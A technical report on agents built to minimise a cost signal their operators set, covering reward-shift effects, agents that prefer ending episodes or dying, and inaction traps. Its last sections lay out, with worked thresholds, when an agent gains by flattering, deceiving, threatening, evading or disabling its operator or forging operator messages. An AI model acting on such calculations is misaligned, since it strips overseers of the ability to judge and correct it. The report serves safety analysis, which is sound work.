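# Agents built to minimise a signal their operators control

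## What it means for an agent to minimise a signal

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Designers usually write the objective as a number to maximise, such as points in a game, but they can equally write it as a number to minimise, such as a penalty, an error, a running time or a complaint score. Sometimes the people who run the system also decide what that number will be. The agent's success then depends on their judgement and on the equipment that transmits it to the agent. The literature has no settled name for this kind of agent, so this report calls it a "signal minimiser". Its operators are the people who decide the signal's value, or a system that does so on their behalf.

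### The loop

The usual description of such an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on the subject, divides the world into an agent and an environment. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and selects an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given the state. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, which may mean accepting a poor reward now for better ones later.

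Sutton and Barto count anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and sensors. They also include the computation of the reward, even when it happens inside the machine, because the reward defines the task. The boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of the agent's absolute control, but the agent may know things beyond it, including exactly how its reward is computed.

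A signal minimiser's environment includes the operator, the operator's controls and the wiring, as well as the work itself. The agent's actions may affect any of them. The textbook's model assumes that the agent cannot rewrite the reward at will, but somebody has to make that true of a physical machine.

### The dial and the objective

Suppose an office agent works a ten-hour day answering correspondence, booking travel and preparing documents. Once an hour, an operator sets a dissatisfaction dial marked from 0 to 10, and $c_t$ is the setting at hour $t$. The setting averages 2 when the agent does good work, since even a contented operator finds some fault, and 8 when the agent is idle. The settings therefore add up to about 20 over a full day of good work, about 80 over a full day of idleness, and about 44 over a day with six good hours and four idle ones.

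The agent's objective is to find the policy that minimises

$$E\left[c_1 + \gamma c_2 + \gamma^2 c_3 + \dots + \gamma^9 c_{10}\right].$$

The $E$ stands for expected value, an average over everything the agent cannot predict, such as the operator's mood. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later readings. At $\gamma = 1$ every hour counts equally. At $\gamma = 0.9$ each hour counts a tenth less than the hour before, and the two totals shrink to about 13 and 52. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reading counts.

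Discounting matters most in tasks with no natural end, where a plain sum would grow without limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a dial that read 2 every hour forever would have a discounted sum of $2/(1-0.9) = 20$, the same as the plain sum over ten hours.

Most work in reinforcement learning is about maximising reward, but a cost $c_t$ can be turned into a reward by setting $r_t = -c_t$. The expected discounted sum of the rewards is then minus the expected discounted sum of the costs, so any policy that minimises the second maximises the first. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give the same identity for any cost function. Every theorem and algorithm for maximising reward therefore also applies to minimising cost. The office agent's costs, which run from 0 to 10, become rewards from −10 to 0, so the highest reward it can get for an hour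 is 0.

The formula contains dial readings and no mention of correspondence or travel. Three routes lead to a low total:

- The agent can do the task, so that the operator has less to be dissatisfied about.
- It can influence the operator, so that the same work receives a lower setting.
- It can alter the channel, which is everything physical or digital between the operator's judgement and the number the agent receives.

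### What the formula leaves open

Somebody or something has to set $c_t$. In the office, a person does it by hand. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a can-collecting robot a negative reward when somebody yells at it, which also lets a person control the signal, though crudely. A designer can also fix a formula in advance or have another program set the signal. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes one such proposal, in which a neural network computes the reward from the agent's interactions with its user and its environment.

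The signal also has a floor, the lowest value it can take, which is 0 on the dial. Control theory, the engineering discipline concerned with steering physical systems, mostly uses the same floor. Vernade and colleagues explain that its costs are often positive and that the target is a state with zero cost. In other tasks, the agent can't reach zero while it is still working. Sutton and Barto describe a hole of golf as a penalty of one for every stroke until the ball drops. Each stroke adds the same penalty however good it is, so the player can lower the total only by finishing in fewer strokes.

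The signal also needs a default value, which is what the agent receives, or what its designers count it as receiving, when nobody sends anything. If the operator goes home without touching the dial, the reading might stay where it was, drop to 0 or jump to 10. All three are defensible, but they give the agent quite different reasons to care whether the operator is at the desk.

A deadline is the moment after which the signal no longer counts, or the moment when somebody reads it. In the office example, the tenth reading is the last that counts. In a variant, somebody might ignore the hourly settings and read the signal once, at closing time.

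An episode is a stretch of interaction with a beginning and an end, over which the signal adds up. The clock ends the office agent's episode. A robot's trip through a maze ends when the robot gets out, so its own actions determine how long the penalties continue. Sutton and Barto give −1 per time step as the common choice for that task because it encourages a fast escape. Their textbook treats the end of an episode as entry into a state that generates only zero rewards from then on. An agent that collects positive points therefore stops earning when its episode ends, while the office agent gets the best number the dial can show.

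### Designs that already have this form

Control engineers minimise costs as a matter of routine. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) sets the two vocabularies side by side, with reward matched to negative stage cost and total reward to negative accumulated cost. A standard case is the linear-quadratic regulator, whose cost at each step is

$$s_t^{\top} Q s_t + a_t^{\top} R a_t.$$

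Here $s_t$ measures how far the system is from its target and $a_t$ is the control it applies. The designer chooses the matrices $Q$ and $R$ to set how much deviation matters compared with effort. The cost is zero when the system is at its target and the controller applies no control.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposes a more ambitious design. A cost module drives the agent's behaviour, and its single output measures the agent's "discomfort". The agent's ultimate goal is to keep the output of one part of the module, the intrinsic cost, low over the long run. A second part, the critic, learns to predict future values of the intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives damage to the agent and breaches of hard-coded behavioural constraints as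 examples of what the intrinsic cost would register.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside interference may change the intrinsic cost, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. But the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module, the configurator, can adjust the weights to suit the task, so the cost is not entirely fixed. It can also fall below zero, because LeCun allows pleasure to count as negative cost. One reply, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, locates the main difficulty of making such an agent controllable and kind in the intrinsic cost module. That seems the right place to look, because if the agent's whole behaviour follows from what the module counts as discomfort, then making the module unchangeable also makes any mistake in it permanent.

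Biology supplies a third case. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model an animal whose body has a setpoint for temperature, glucose and so on. They call the distance from the setpoint the drive, $D$, and define reward as the fall in drive from one moment to the next. They then prove that, for an animal that discounts the future, the policy collecting the most reward is also the policy with the smallest discounted sum of deviations. A version in discrete steps shows why:

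$$\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1} D_t.$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is given, so the animal can raise the left side only by lowering the sum on the right. Without discounting, the factor $(1-\gamma)$ is zero and the result no longer holds. Keramati and Gutkin compare this to an hour's hill walk between two fixed points. If each step down earns as many points as a step up loses, all routes between the two points score the same, and a walker who spends the hour on the summit does as well as one who goes straight to the valley floor. With discounting, an early descent earns more than a late one.

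In these three designs, no person sets the signal hour by hour. The regulator's cost comes from a formula, LeCun's from a hard-wired module, and the animal's from its own physiology. The office dial has the same mathematics, but its signal depends on a person's opinion, which the agent's behaviour can influence.

### A signal that trains an agent and a signal an agent pursues

A cost function can shape a system's behaviour without the system seeking to lower the cost. For a linear-quadratic regulator, the engineer uses the cost function to derive the best controller, which is a fixed rule, $a_t = K s_t$, that multiplies the measured state by a matrix. The controller receives no cost reading while it runs. Its actions keep the cost low only because the engineer chose $K$ to minimise it.

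LeCun's architecture can choose actions in two ways. In its deliberate mode, the agent literally tries to minimise cost. It proposes a sequence of actions, predicts the states that would follow, adds up their predicted costs and searches for a sequence with a lower total. LeCun also describes training a quick, reactive policy to imitate the results of that search. This policy picks actions directly from the perceived state, without evaluating the cost. The two may behave identically on familiar tasks.

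The same ambiguity arises when engineers train the office agent on thousands of simulated days, adjusting it after each one to lower the dial. The resulting agent might aim at a low dial, well-kept correspondence or a pleased operator, or it might have no real aim at all. Nobody could tell which by watching it on an ordinary day, because good work lowers the dial in every case.

Trying to lower the dial and trying to answer the letters lead to different choices only when answering the letters is not the best way to lower the dial. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* bases a test on such cases, defining a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task completed over the task completed without reward. By the same test, a signal minimiser in the full sense would choose a reading of 0 with the letters unanswered over a reading of 8 with all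 of them answered. The test concerns choices, so the agent need not contain an explicit representation of the signal. Whether training produces agents that pass the test is disputed. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, for one, argues that a planning agent trained by reward is generally trying to do something other than maximise the reward signal.

### Wires, levers and relief

The word "wireheading" recalls experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University in Montreal, implanted an electrode in a rat's brain and used a hand-held button to give it a brief current whenever it entered one corner of a box. Thompson (1999) recounts in the memoir *James Olds* that the rat kept going back to that corner, and that Olds could steer it almost anywhere by rewarding each step in the right direction. Olds and his colleague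 Peter Milner then gave rats a lever to stimulate themselves, and reported the effect in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). With electrodes in parts of the hypothalamus, rats pressed about 2,000 times an hour. In *Pleasure Centers in the Brain*, Olds describes hungry rats that had 45 minutes a day to eat. They gave up food almost entirely once they could have the current instead, and would have starved if the experimenter had not stepped in. Writers on AI borrowed the word for an agent that, in the phrase of *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, intervenes in the provision of its own reward, though they disagree about exactly what the word covers.

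A signal minimiser seeks relief from an unpleasant signal instead of seeking a pleasant one. Shortly before Olds's discovery, José Delgado, Warren Roberts and Neal Miller at Yale had found places in the brain where animals behaved as though the current hurt and learned to avoid whatever brought it on. Miller was the leading advocate of drive-reduction theory, which held that animals learn only when some discomfort lessens, so their behaviour tends towards rest. Olds's rats were strong evidence against that as an account of all motivation, and *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, a review, says such electrode studies did much to move the field towards theories of positive incentives. Drive reduction is still a coherent specification for a machine, and the dial implements it. A rat with a lever for a pleasant current can always gain by pressing again, whereas one that can shut off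 a painful current has nothing further to gain once it stops, provided that it stays off.

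## How the zero point and the end of an episode change behaviour

Moving a cost scale up or down, unlike flipping its sign, often changes how an agent behaves. Suppose the office agent's operator swaps the dissatisfaction dial for a satisfaction dial that reads $10 - c_t$. A ten-hour day of good work, which totalled 20 on the old dial, totals 80 on the new one, and a day of idleness goes from 80 to 20. The best policy is the same under either dial if the day lasts ten hours whatever the agent does. But suppose the agent can end the day early by crashing the computer it runs on. A crash after one good hour leaves the old dial's total at 2, which is better than the 20 for a full day of good work. On the new dial, the same crash loses 72 of the 80 points.

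### Adding a constant to every step

If a designer adds a constant $k$ to the cost of every step, the total over $T$ steps becomes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(c_t + k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t + kT.$$

When the episode length $T$ is the same for every policy, adding a constant $k$ at each step shifts all the totals equally and preserves their order. When the agent's choices affect $T$, a positive $k$ favours short episodes and a negative $k$ favours long ones. The satisfaction dial combines a sign flip with a shift of $k = -10$, and the shift is what matters for an agent that can end the episode.

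With discounting, the added term becomes $k(1-\gamma^T)/(1-\gamma)$, which still depends on $T$. If the interaction never ends, the term is $k/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the shift does not change which policy is best, but it can still hurt learning. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) found that standard discounted methods perform much worse on continuing problems after a constant shift, while methods that first subtract the average reward are unaffected. A likely reason is that the learner has to detect small differences between much larger values. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a shift of 10 adds 1,000 to the value of every state.

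### The goal and the pit

A robot on a grid receives a signal of 1 for each step and is built to minimise the total. A goal lies 8 steps away and a pit lies 2 steps away, and reaching either one ends the episode. The total is 8 for the goal and 2 for the pit, so the robot walks into the pit, even if it knows exactly where the goal is and plans flawlessly.

A charge for falling into the pit can reverse the choice. The pit then costs 2 plus the charge, while the goal costs 8, so the charge has to exceed 6. A bonus of more than 6 at the goal would also work. The threshold depends on the layout. If the robot starts 20 steps from the goal and 2 from the pit, a charge of 7 makes the pit cost 9 and the goal 20, so the robot still chooses the pit. Discounting also changes the threshold. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the route to the pit costs about 1.9 before any charge and the route to the goal about 5.7,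 so a charge of about 4.2, applied on the second step, makes them equal.

Adding 1.5 to the reward for every step also removes the pit's appeal, since each step now earns 0.5 instead of losing 1. The goal is worth 4 and the pit 1. But a robot that walks in circles for 100 steps earns 50 and can carry on. Discounting at 0.9 doesn't fix this, because circling forever is worth 5 and going straight to the goal about 2.8. *RL Solutions Chap3*, a set of worked answers to exercises in Sutton and Barto's textbook, describes the same effect in familiar games, where the agent would rather stay in the maze and would prefer the tic-tac-toe wins that take the most turns. No constant solves the robot's problem, because the pit is best if the constant is below 1, lingering is best if it is above 1, and every route scores zero if it is exactly 1.

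Designers therefore tend to set the penalty for a bad ending separately. *Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) trains a policy to solve optimisation problems with a penalty of 1 for each call to a resource-intensive simulator, up to a budget of $L$ calls. With only that penalty, the policy could get a perfect total of zero by never calling the simulator and never solving anything. To prevent this, the paper adds a final penalty of $(L - l) + 1$ to any unsuccessful run, where $l$ is the number of calls already made. Every failure then has a total penalty of $L + 1$, one more than the worst success. The same rule with a cap of 20 steps would give the robot a penalty of 19 for the pit, wherever the goal was. The rule requires somebody to know the cap and to recognise every failure.

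*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that when the time limit is short, a simulated pedestrian that minimises energy use may do best by standing still until the episode ends. The paper proposes an extra penalty for not reaching the destination.

The ChinAI newsletter's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes an example of the pit problem that spread on the Chinese web. A simulated wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 for each second of delay and lost 1 for running into a rock, which killed it. After 20,000 rounds of training, the wolf had learned to run into the rock. This made sense for a wolf that seldom caught anything, because it lost as many points in ten seconds of fruitless chasing as it did by hitting the rock. If a chase lasted 30 seconds, the wolf would have needed to succeed about one time in five to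 do better than hitting the rock. One of the designers blamed the short training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep with more of it. The scoring favoured quitting until the wolf could hunt well, which is a problem because every learner begins unskilled.

### Death as missing probability

In these examples the zero after the end is a convention, and another number could have been chosen. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies agents for which the zero arises without anyone choosing it. The paper starts from AIXI, an idealised agent that learns by weighing every computable hypothesis about its environment and then plans optimally. No computer can run it, but theorists use it to reason about very capable agents.

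AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, which assign probabilities that may add up to less than 1. After some action, a hypothesis might give probability 0.6 to one percept (an observation together with a reward) and 0.3 to another, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that no percept arrives at all. Since the agent acts only in response to percepts, it never acts again, and they call this death. For a history $h$ and action $a$ in an environment $\mu$, the probability of death is

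$$L_\mu(h, a) = 1 - \sum_{e} \mu(e \mid h, a),$$

where the sum runs over all possible percepts $e$.

Their Theorem 5 shows that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and where the reward is always 0. The proof builds a second environment that sends the missing probability to such a state. Because the reward there is always 0, the new state adds nothing to the expected total, so any policy has the same value in both environments.

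The next two theorems concern a version of the agent that knows its true environment. For this agent, shifting rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of 0, because all later percepts have probability 0. If rewards are never negative, some alternative has a value above 0, so the agent avoids the fatal action (Theorem 7). If rewards are always negative, every alternative that doesn't kill the agent has a value below 0, so the agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

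The proofs take only a few lines because they rest on strong assumptions. Rewards are bounded, the agent calculates expected totals exactly, at least one action has a value other than zero, and death is certain. The proofs also assume that nobody has added an explicit reward for being dead, which a designer could set as low as necessary. Theorem 8 further requires rewards to be strictly below zero. An agent that could hold the office dial at 0 forever would be indifferent between that and dying, but one whose operator always finds a little fault and never sets the dial below 2 would strictly prefer to die.

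A risk of death creates a similar incentive. Suppose an agent receives a penalty of 1 for every step it survives, with no discounting, and dies with probability 0.1 at each step. Its expected total penalty is 9. Doubling the risk to 0.2 lowers that total to 4, so the agent does better by taking the greater risk.

An agent that has to learn its environment is less predictable. Martin and colleagues prove that as AIXI survives risks, it shifts its belief towards the view that there were none, because the only contrary evidence would be its own death, which it cannot observe. Its estimate of the chance of dying on the path it follows tends to zero, though it may still believe that a cliff it has never jumped off would kill it. With negative rewards, such an agent might stop expecting relief from dangers it had survived but still seek it in dangers it hadn't tried. Martin and colleagues tentatively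 suggest using an agent's wish to die as a tripwire against runaway self-improvement, but add that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

### Imitation learning

Engineers found the same effect in adversarial imitation learning, which trains a machine to copy an expert. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the learner's. It outputs $D$, its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert, and the learner's reward rises with $D$. Two reward formulas are common: $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative, and $\log D$, which is never positive. Both encourage expert-like actions, but the software usually assigns zero reward to everything after an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) showed that, as a result, the choice of formula can influence whether the learner prolongs episodes or ends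 them early.

Their smallest example has two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. With the positive formula, the first move earns about 0.30 and the second about 0.48. A learner could step back from state 2 to state 1, which earns roughly nothing, and then repeat the first move before finishing. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The direct route would be worth more only if the first move earned less than about 2% of what the last move earns.

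Kostrikov and colleagues then tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that scores well by staying upright and hopping forward. They used the positive formula with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for everything, so the robot received the same reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still scored around 1,000 points, about a third of the expert's score and more than a robot trained by directly copying the expert's actions. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned to imitate, since a constant reward for staying upright is enough to achieve a good part of it.

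The bias harms performance on tasks where speed matters, such as two simulated ones in which a robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block up against another. People wearing virtual-reality headsets supplied 600 demonstrations. With the positive formula and the usual zero at the end, the arm completely failed to recover the demonstrated behaviour. Kostrikov and colleagues' remedy is to learn a reward for having finished, by having the discriminator score the end state like any other. With that change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The idea also led to a standard check in *DERAIL* (2020), a suite of diagnostic tasks. Two of its tasks differ only in whether every step gives a reward of +1 or −1, which exposes algorithms that favour long or short episodes whatever the reward.

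However, a single learned reward for finishing can't distinguish a good ending from a bad one. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested whether this matters on five grid tasks. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only opening the red door completes the task. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode just as reaching the goal does, so it resembles the pit example. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task.

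| Reward given to the learner | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never negative | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Never positive | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Constant negative, no demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Discriminator-Actor-Critic | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Either sign | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

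The row with a constant negative reward tests the bias most directly, because the agent's only signal is a fixed penalty for each step. The agent always solves Empty, where finishing the episode means succeeding. It never succeeds in RedBlueDoors, where opening the blue door straight away ends the episode sooner. A trained discriminator restores most of the lost performance even when its reward is never positive, so information about the task can largely outweigh the bias. The differences among the better methods are less certain, because the figures come from 20 runs on each of three random seeds and the results varied widely. Jena and colleagues also wrote their own version of Discriminator-Actor-Critic, which learned only from fresh data, whereas the original reuses old data.

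Their preferred reward, in the last row, is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can take either sign. If a perfect discriminator gives $+R$ for an expert action and $-R$ for any other, a learner that loops to put off finishing must make a non-expert move each time round, and the loss cancels the gain. A learner that quits early by a non-expert move loses $R$ at the last step, where the expert would have earned it. If non-expert moves earned 0 instead, looping would earn more than finishing whenever $\gamma$ was above about 0.62. But real discriminators aren't perfect, and a reward that can take both signs helps only if the learner receives both. Kostrikov and colleagues had already observed that early in training it is easy to tell learner from expert, so the same formula gives mostly negative rewards and learners tend to finish early.

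### Language models that can stop or do nothing

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train language-model agents to complete tasks while following rules, such as checking a precondition before acting, and penalise them for each violation. When the penalty was the only signal, task success fell to zero on every random seed, since an agent that does nothing breaks no rules. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. They report high variance in the larger models they tested and rely more on the pattern than on the exact size of the effect.

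Adding a reward for the finished task removed the trap. On a benchmark of command-line work, agents trained with both signals committed 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for agents trained on the outcome alone. They also took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of 4, so they weren't avoiding violations by doing nothing. Success was low in both groups, at around one task in ten. Li and Shi advise penalising specific bad actions and never a lack of progress, because the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. The office dial's penalty of 8 for an idle hour avoids this problem only because the hours pass whether or not the agent acts.

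In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model generates an image, inspects it and either edits it or declares it done. The main design gives a penalty of 0.5 for declaring a wrong image done and no bonus for declaring a correct one done. A variant added a bonus for stopping on a correct image and a penalty for editing one that was already correct, which lowered the confidence at which stopping breaks even from 100% to 50%. Final accuracy fell from 82 to 79, and in 112 of the 116 remaining failures the model had declared a wrong image done. The comparison used one seed, so the three-point drop is weak evidence by itself, but a lower threshold for stopping would be expected to produce this kind of failure.

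### Avoidance learning

Some agents receive only an occasional signal that something is wrong, not a running total. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) defines success for such an agent as reaching a point after which it never receives the signal again. Because the signal is yes-or-no, it has no zero point to shift, and the agent doesn't weigh one bad outcome against several good ones.

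Ameloot's algorithm, A-learning, begins by permitting every action in response to every feature the agent can observe. If an action triggers the aversive signal, the algorithm deletes that action for all the features present and restarts the task. It does the same if an action leads to a state where no permitted action remains, so the deletions spread backwards from a danger to the paths that lead to it. The algorithm never restores a deleted pairing of feature and action, and there are finitely many pairings, so the deletions must eventually stop.

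Theorem 4.5 gives two guarantees. A strategy here is a set of pairings that, if followed, can never bring the signal or lead to a state where the set permits no action. The first guarantee is that A-learning never deletes any part of a strategy. The first pairing it deleted would have to have brought the signal, which the definition rules out, or led to a state with no permitted action, which is impossible because the strategy's own pairing for that state would still be there. The second guarantee is that once deletions have stopped, an agent starting in a state that still has a permitted action never meets the signal again, since another signal would cause another deletion. In general, though, nobody can tell from the outside that the last deletion has happened.

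A-learning is deliberately unforgiving. Ameloot compares it with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. The agent chooses between an action that always gives +1 and one that gives +5 for 800 uses, then −10 for the next 800, and so on. With a fixed learning rate, Q-learning's estimate for the second action swings back and forth indefinitely. A-learning treats the −10 as an aversive signal and drops the action the first time the signal appears. It would do the same if the −10 came only once in a million uses. The guarantees also hold if the signal sometimes fails to arrive. Ameloot notes that fewer signals make the agent's task easier, so an agent whose operators never send one succeeds immediately.

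To make an avoidance learner do something useful, someone has to send the signal when it fails to act as well as when it acts harmfully. Ameloot does this in a navigation task by sending the signal when the agent takes too long to reach its target. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes an agent that received no signal for failing to act. A simulated supervisor pressed an emergency stop whenever a lunar lander came down too fast near the ground. The agent, trained only to avoid the stop, learned to stay away from the ground instead of landing, because each stop carried a penalty of 1 and hovering carried none.

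Pronovost and colleagues trace the difficulty to how much the interventions reveal. Only one policy is acceptable if a supervisor stops every departure from the best action, but many are if the supervisor forbids only a single action in a single state, and most of those may be useless. Their own method favours policies close to the one the agent started with, which already contained some information about the task, and the resulting agent landed. When they built a starting policy that contained only the information in the interventions, the advantage disappeared. The supervisors in all of these experiments were programs, and a human supervisor might well also intervene out of boredom when the lander hovered.

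### Reward and punishment as mirror images

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, ask whether anything in the theory favours reward over punishment. They use a proposed measure of intelligence that adds up an agent's expected total reward across all suitable computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. The original measure used rewards from 0 to 1, while theirs allows rewards from −1 to 1.

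For each agent, Alexander and Hutter define a dual, which acts as the original would if every reward it had seen had the opposite sign. Each environment also has a dual, which gives the opposite rewards. In the dual environment, the dual agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities as the original agent in the original environment, so its expected total reward is minus the original's (Theorem 5). A signal minimiser is the dual of an ordinary reward maximiser in this sense. Theorem 14 extends the result to the whole measure: if an agent scores $x$, its dual scores $-x$, and an agent that ignores rewards scores 0. The theorem requires that an environment and its dual count as equally simple. Alexander and Hutter show how to arrange this by making every program begin with a keyword specifying its sign convention.

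The symmetry covers negation but not shifts. Rewards between 0 and 1 can become punishments between −1 and 0 by changing $r$ to $-r$ or to $r - 1$. If a fully informed maximiser can't leave, negation will generally change its behaviour, but the shift won't. If it can leave, the shift matters too. Alexander and Hutter give the example of a slot machine: nobody should ever quit one that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, and everybody should immediately quit one that pays between −1 and 0. Subtracting a dollar lowers the payoff of every play but leaves the payoff of quitting at 0.

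## Incentives toward the people who set the signal

So far, the office agent's operator has followed a fixed rule, setting the dial to 2 for good work and 8 for idleness. A real operator is a person the agent can email, flatter, mislead or lock out of the building. The agent's work affects what the operator sees, which affects the operator's judgement, which determines the dial's reading. Because the agent's objective is only to lower that reading, an agent that plans well enough has a reason to influence any step leading to it, whenever doing so would lower the reading more than good work would.

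*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar chain for people who can override an AI system's goal. The system's policy determines its conduct, and the overseers observe that conduct and decide whether to step in. The system may also be able to change what the overseers see without changing what it did. Clark uses this to distinguish earned trust from "capture". The overseers' leniency was earned if the system's best policy would do just as well when they were guaranteed to see its conduct accurately. If it would do worse, the system was relying on a false picture. The test assumes that overseers can understand an accurate picture, and Clark points out that they may lose that ability as systems become more capable.

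### Six ways to influence an operator

| Way | What the agent changes | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying | The work itself | Skill at the task and some knowledge of what the operator likes |
| Persuading | The operator's standards or mood | A way to communicate and a sense of what moves this person |
| Deceiving | The operator's beliefs about the work | Information the operator lacks and can't easily check |
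| Threatening | What an honest setting would cost the operator | Something the operator fears, and a believable ability to bring it about |
| Avoiding | Whether the operator is looking | Knowledge of when somebody is watching, or control over when and where to act |
| Removing | Whether there is an operator at all | The means to disable or exclude a person, and a low reading afterwards |

Only the first requires the agent to answer the letters. None requires malice, and some don't require a plan. An agent that learns by trial and error might find that the operator sets the signal lower when reports arrive late on a Friday, and deliver them then, without knowing that the operator is in a hurry to leave.

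Persuasion can be legitimate. If the operator sets the dial to 4 after misreading a letter, an agent that points this out is correcting a mistake. But the agent may also learn that complaining about a setting gets it lowered, whether or not the setting was fair.

Threats work only if the operator knows about them, which gives the operator a reason to call for help. The agent therefore has to control whom the operator can reach for as long as it needs low readings. Clark's list of responses to overseers includes indispensability, which falls somewhere between satisfying operators and threatening them. The system becomes so useful that overseers would hurt themselves by intervening.

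### When disabling the operator pays

Suppose the agent can try to disable the operator before the first hour, and that the dial reads 0 when nobody touches it. If the attempt succeeds, the day's total is 0. If it fails, the operator leaves the dial at 10 all day and the total is 100. Ten hours of honest work cost 20. With a probability $p$ of success, the attempt has an expected cost of

$$100(1-p),$$

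which is below 20 when $p$ exceeds 0.8. An agent with a 70% chance of success would expect to pay 30 and does better to answer the letters.

If good work brings an average setting of 1 instead of 2, the honest day costs 10 and the threshold rises to 0.9. For an honest total $H$ and a failure total $F$, the attempt pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{H}{F}.$$

A harsh operator who gives good work a 5 lowers the threshold to 0.5, while one who gives it a 0 leaves the agent with nothing to gain. So operators are safer if they are generous towards good work, provided they stay strict enough about bad work that the agent has a reason to prefer good work. A larger penalty for failure also helps, but the dial stops at 10, so the operator can't raise $F$ above 100 in a ten-hour day. The calculation is different for an attempt later in the day, because the agent has less left to gain or lose before the deadline.

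This version assumes that every failed attempt gets caught. Clark allows for attempts that fail without anyone noticing, and gives the net gain over compliance as

$$R = q\Delta - c - p\,(d' - d).$$

Here $q$ is the probability of success, $\Delta$ is what success saves, and $c$ is what the attempt itself adds. The probability of provoking a response is now $p$, and the last bracket is how much worse that response leaves the agent than compliance would. In the office, success saves 20 points and getting caught adds 80, so if the attempt itself adds nothing, it is worthwhile whenever $q$ is more than four times $p$. For example, an attempt that succeeds 10% of the time and gets caught 2% of the time saves 0.4 points on average.

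Milder forms of influence are easier to justify, because people punish them less. Suppose flattery would lower the average setting from 2 to 1.5, reducing the day's total by 5 points, while an operator who saw through it would add 1 to every setting, raising the total by 10. Flattery then lowers the expected total if it works more than twice as often as it backfires. With these numbers, an agent would turn to quiet influence long before force.

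Clark also notes that an agent that removes people loses what they supply, such as electricity, hardware and maintenance. This deters an agent that still has something to accomplish, but not an office agent for which silence counts as 0, since a power cut would produce the same perfect score.

### What silence means

The 0.8 threshold depends as much on the signal's default value as on how harsh the operator is. If the signal defaults to 0 when the operator enters nothing, the agent does best when the operator is away. While nobody is watching, it has no reason to prefer work to idleness.

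If the dial stays where the operator left it, the agent gains by sending the operator away after a low reading. When the first reading is 1, the day's readings total 10 if the operator leaves, compared with an expected 19 if the operator stays. When the first reading is 4, the agent does better if the operator stays.

The dial could also jump to 10 when nobody touches it, like a dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes if the driver lets go. The agent's penalty for a day without an operator would then be 100, so it has a reason to keep the operator well and at the desk. Disabling the operator no longer benefits the agent, however likely the attempt is to succeed. But persuasion, deception and threats still work, and the agent does better with a captive operator who holds the dial at 0 than with a free one who sets it to 2. A forged message from an operator would work just as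 well, though forging one means tampering with the channel. The switch also penalises the agent for innocent absences, which gives it a reason to object when the operator goes home.

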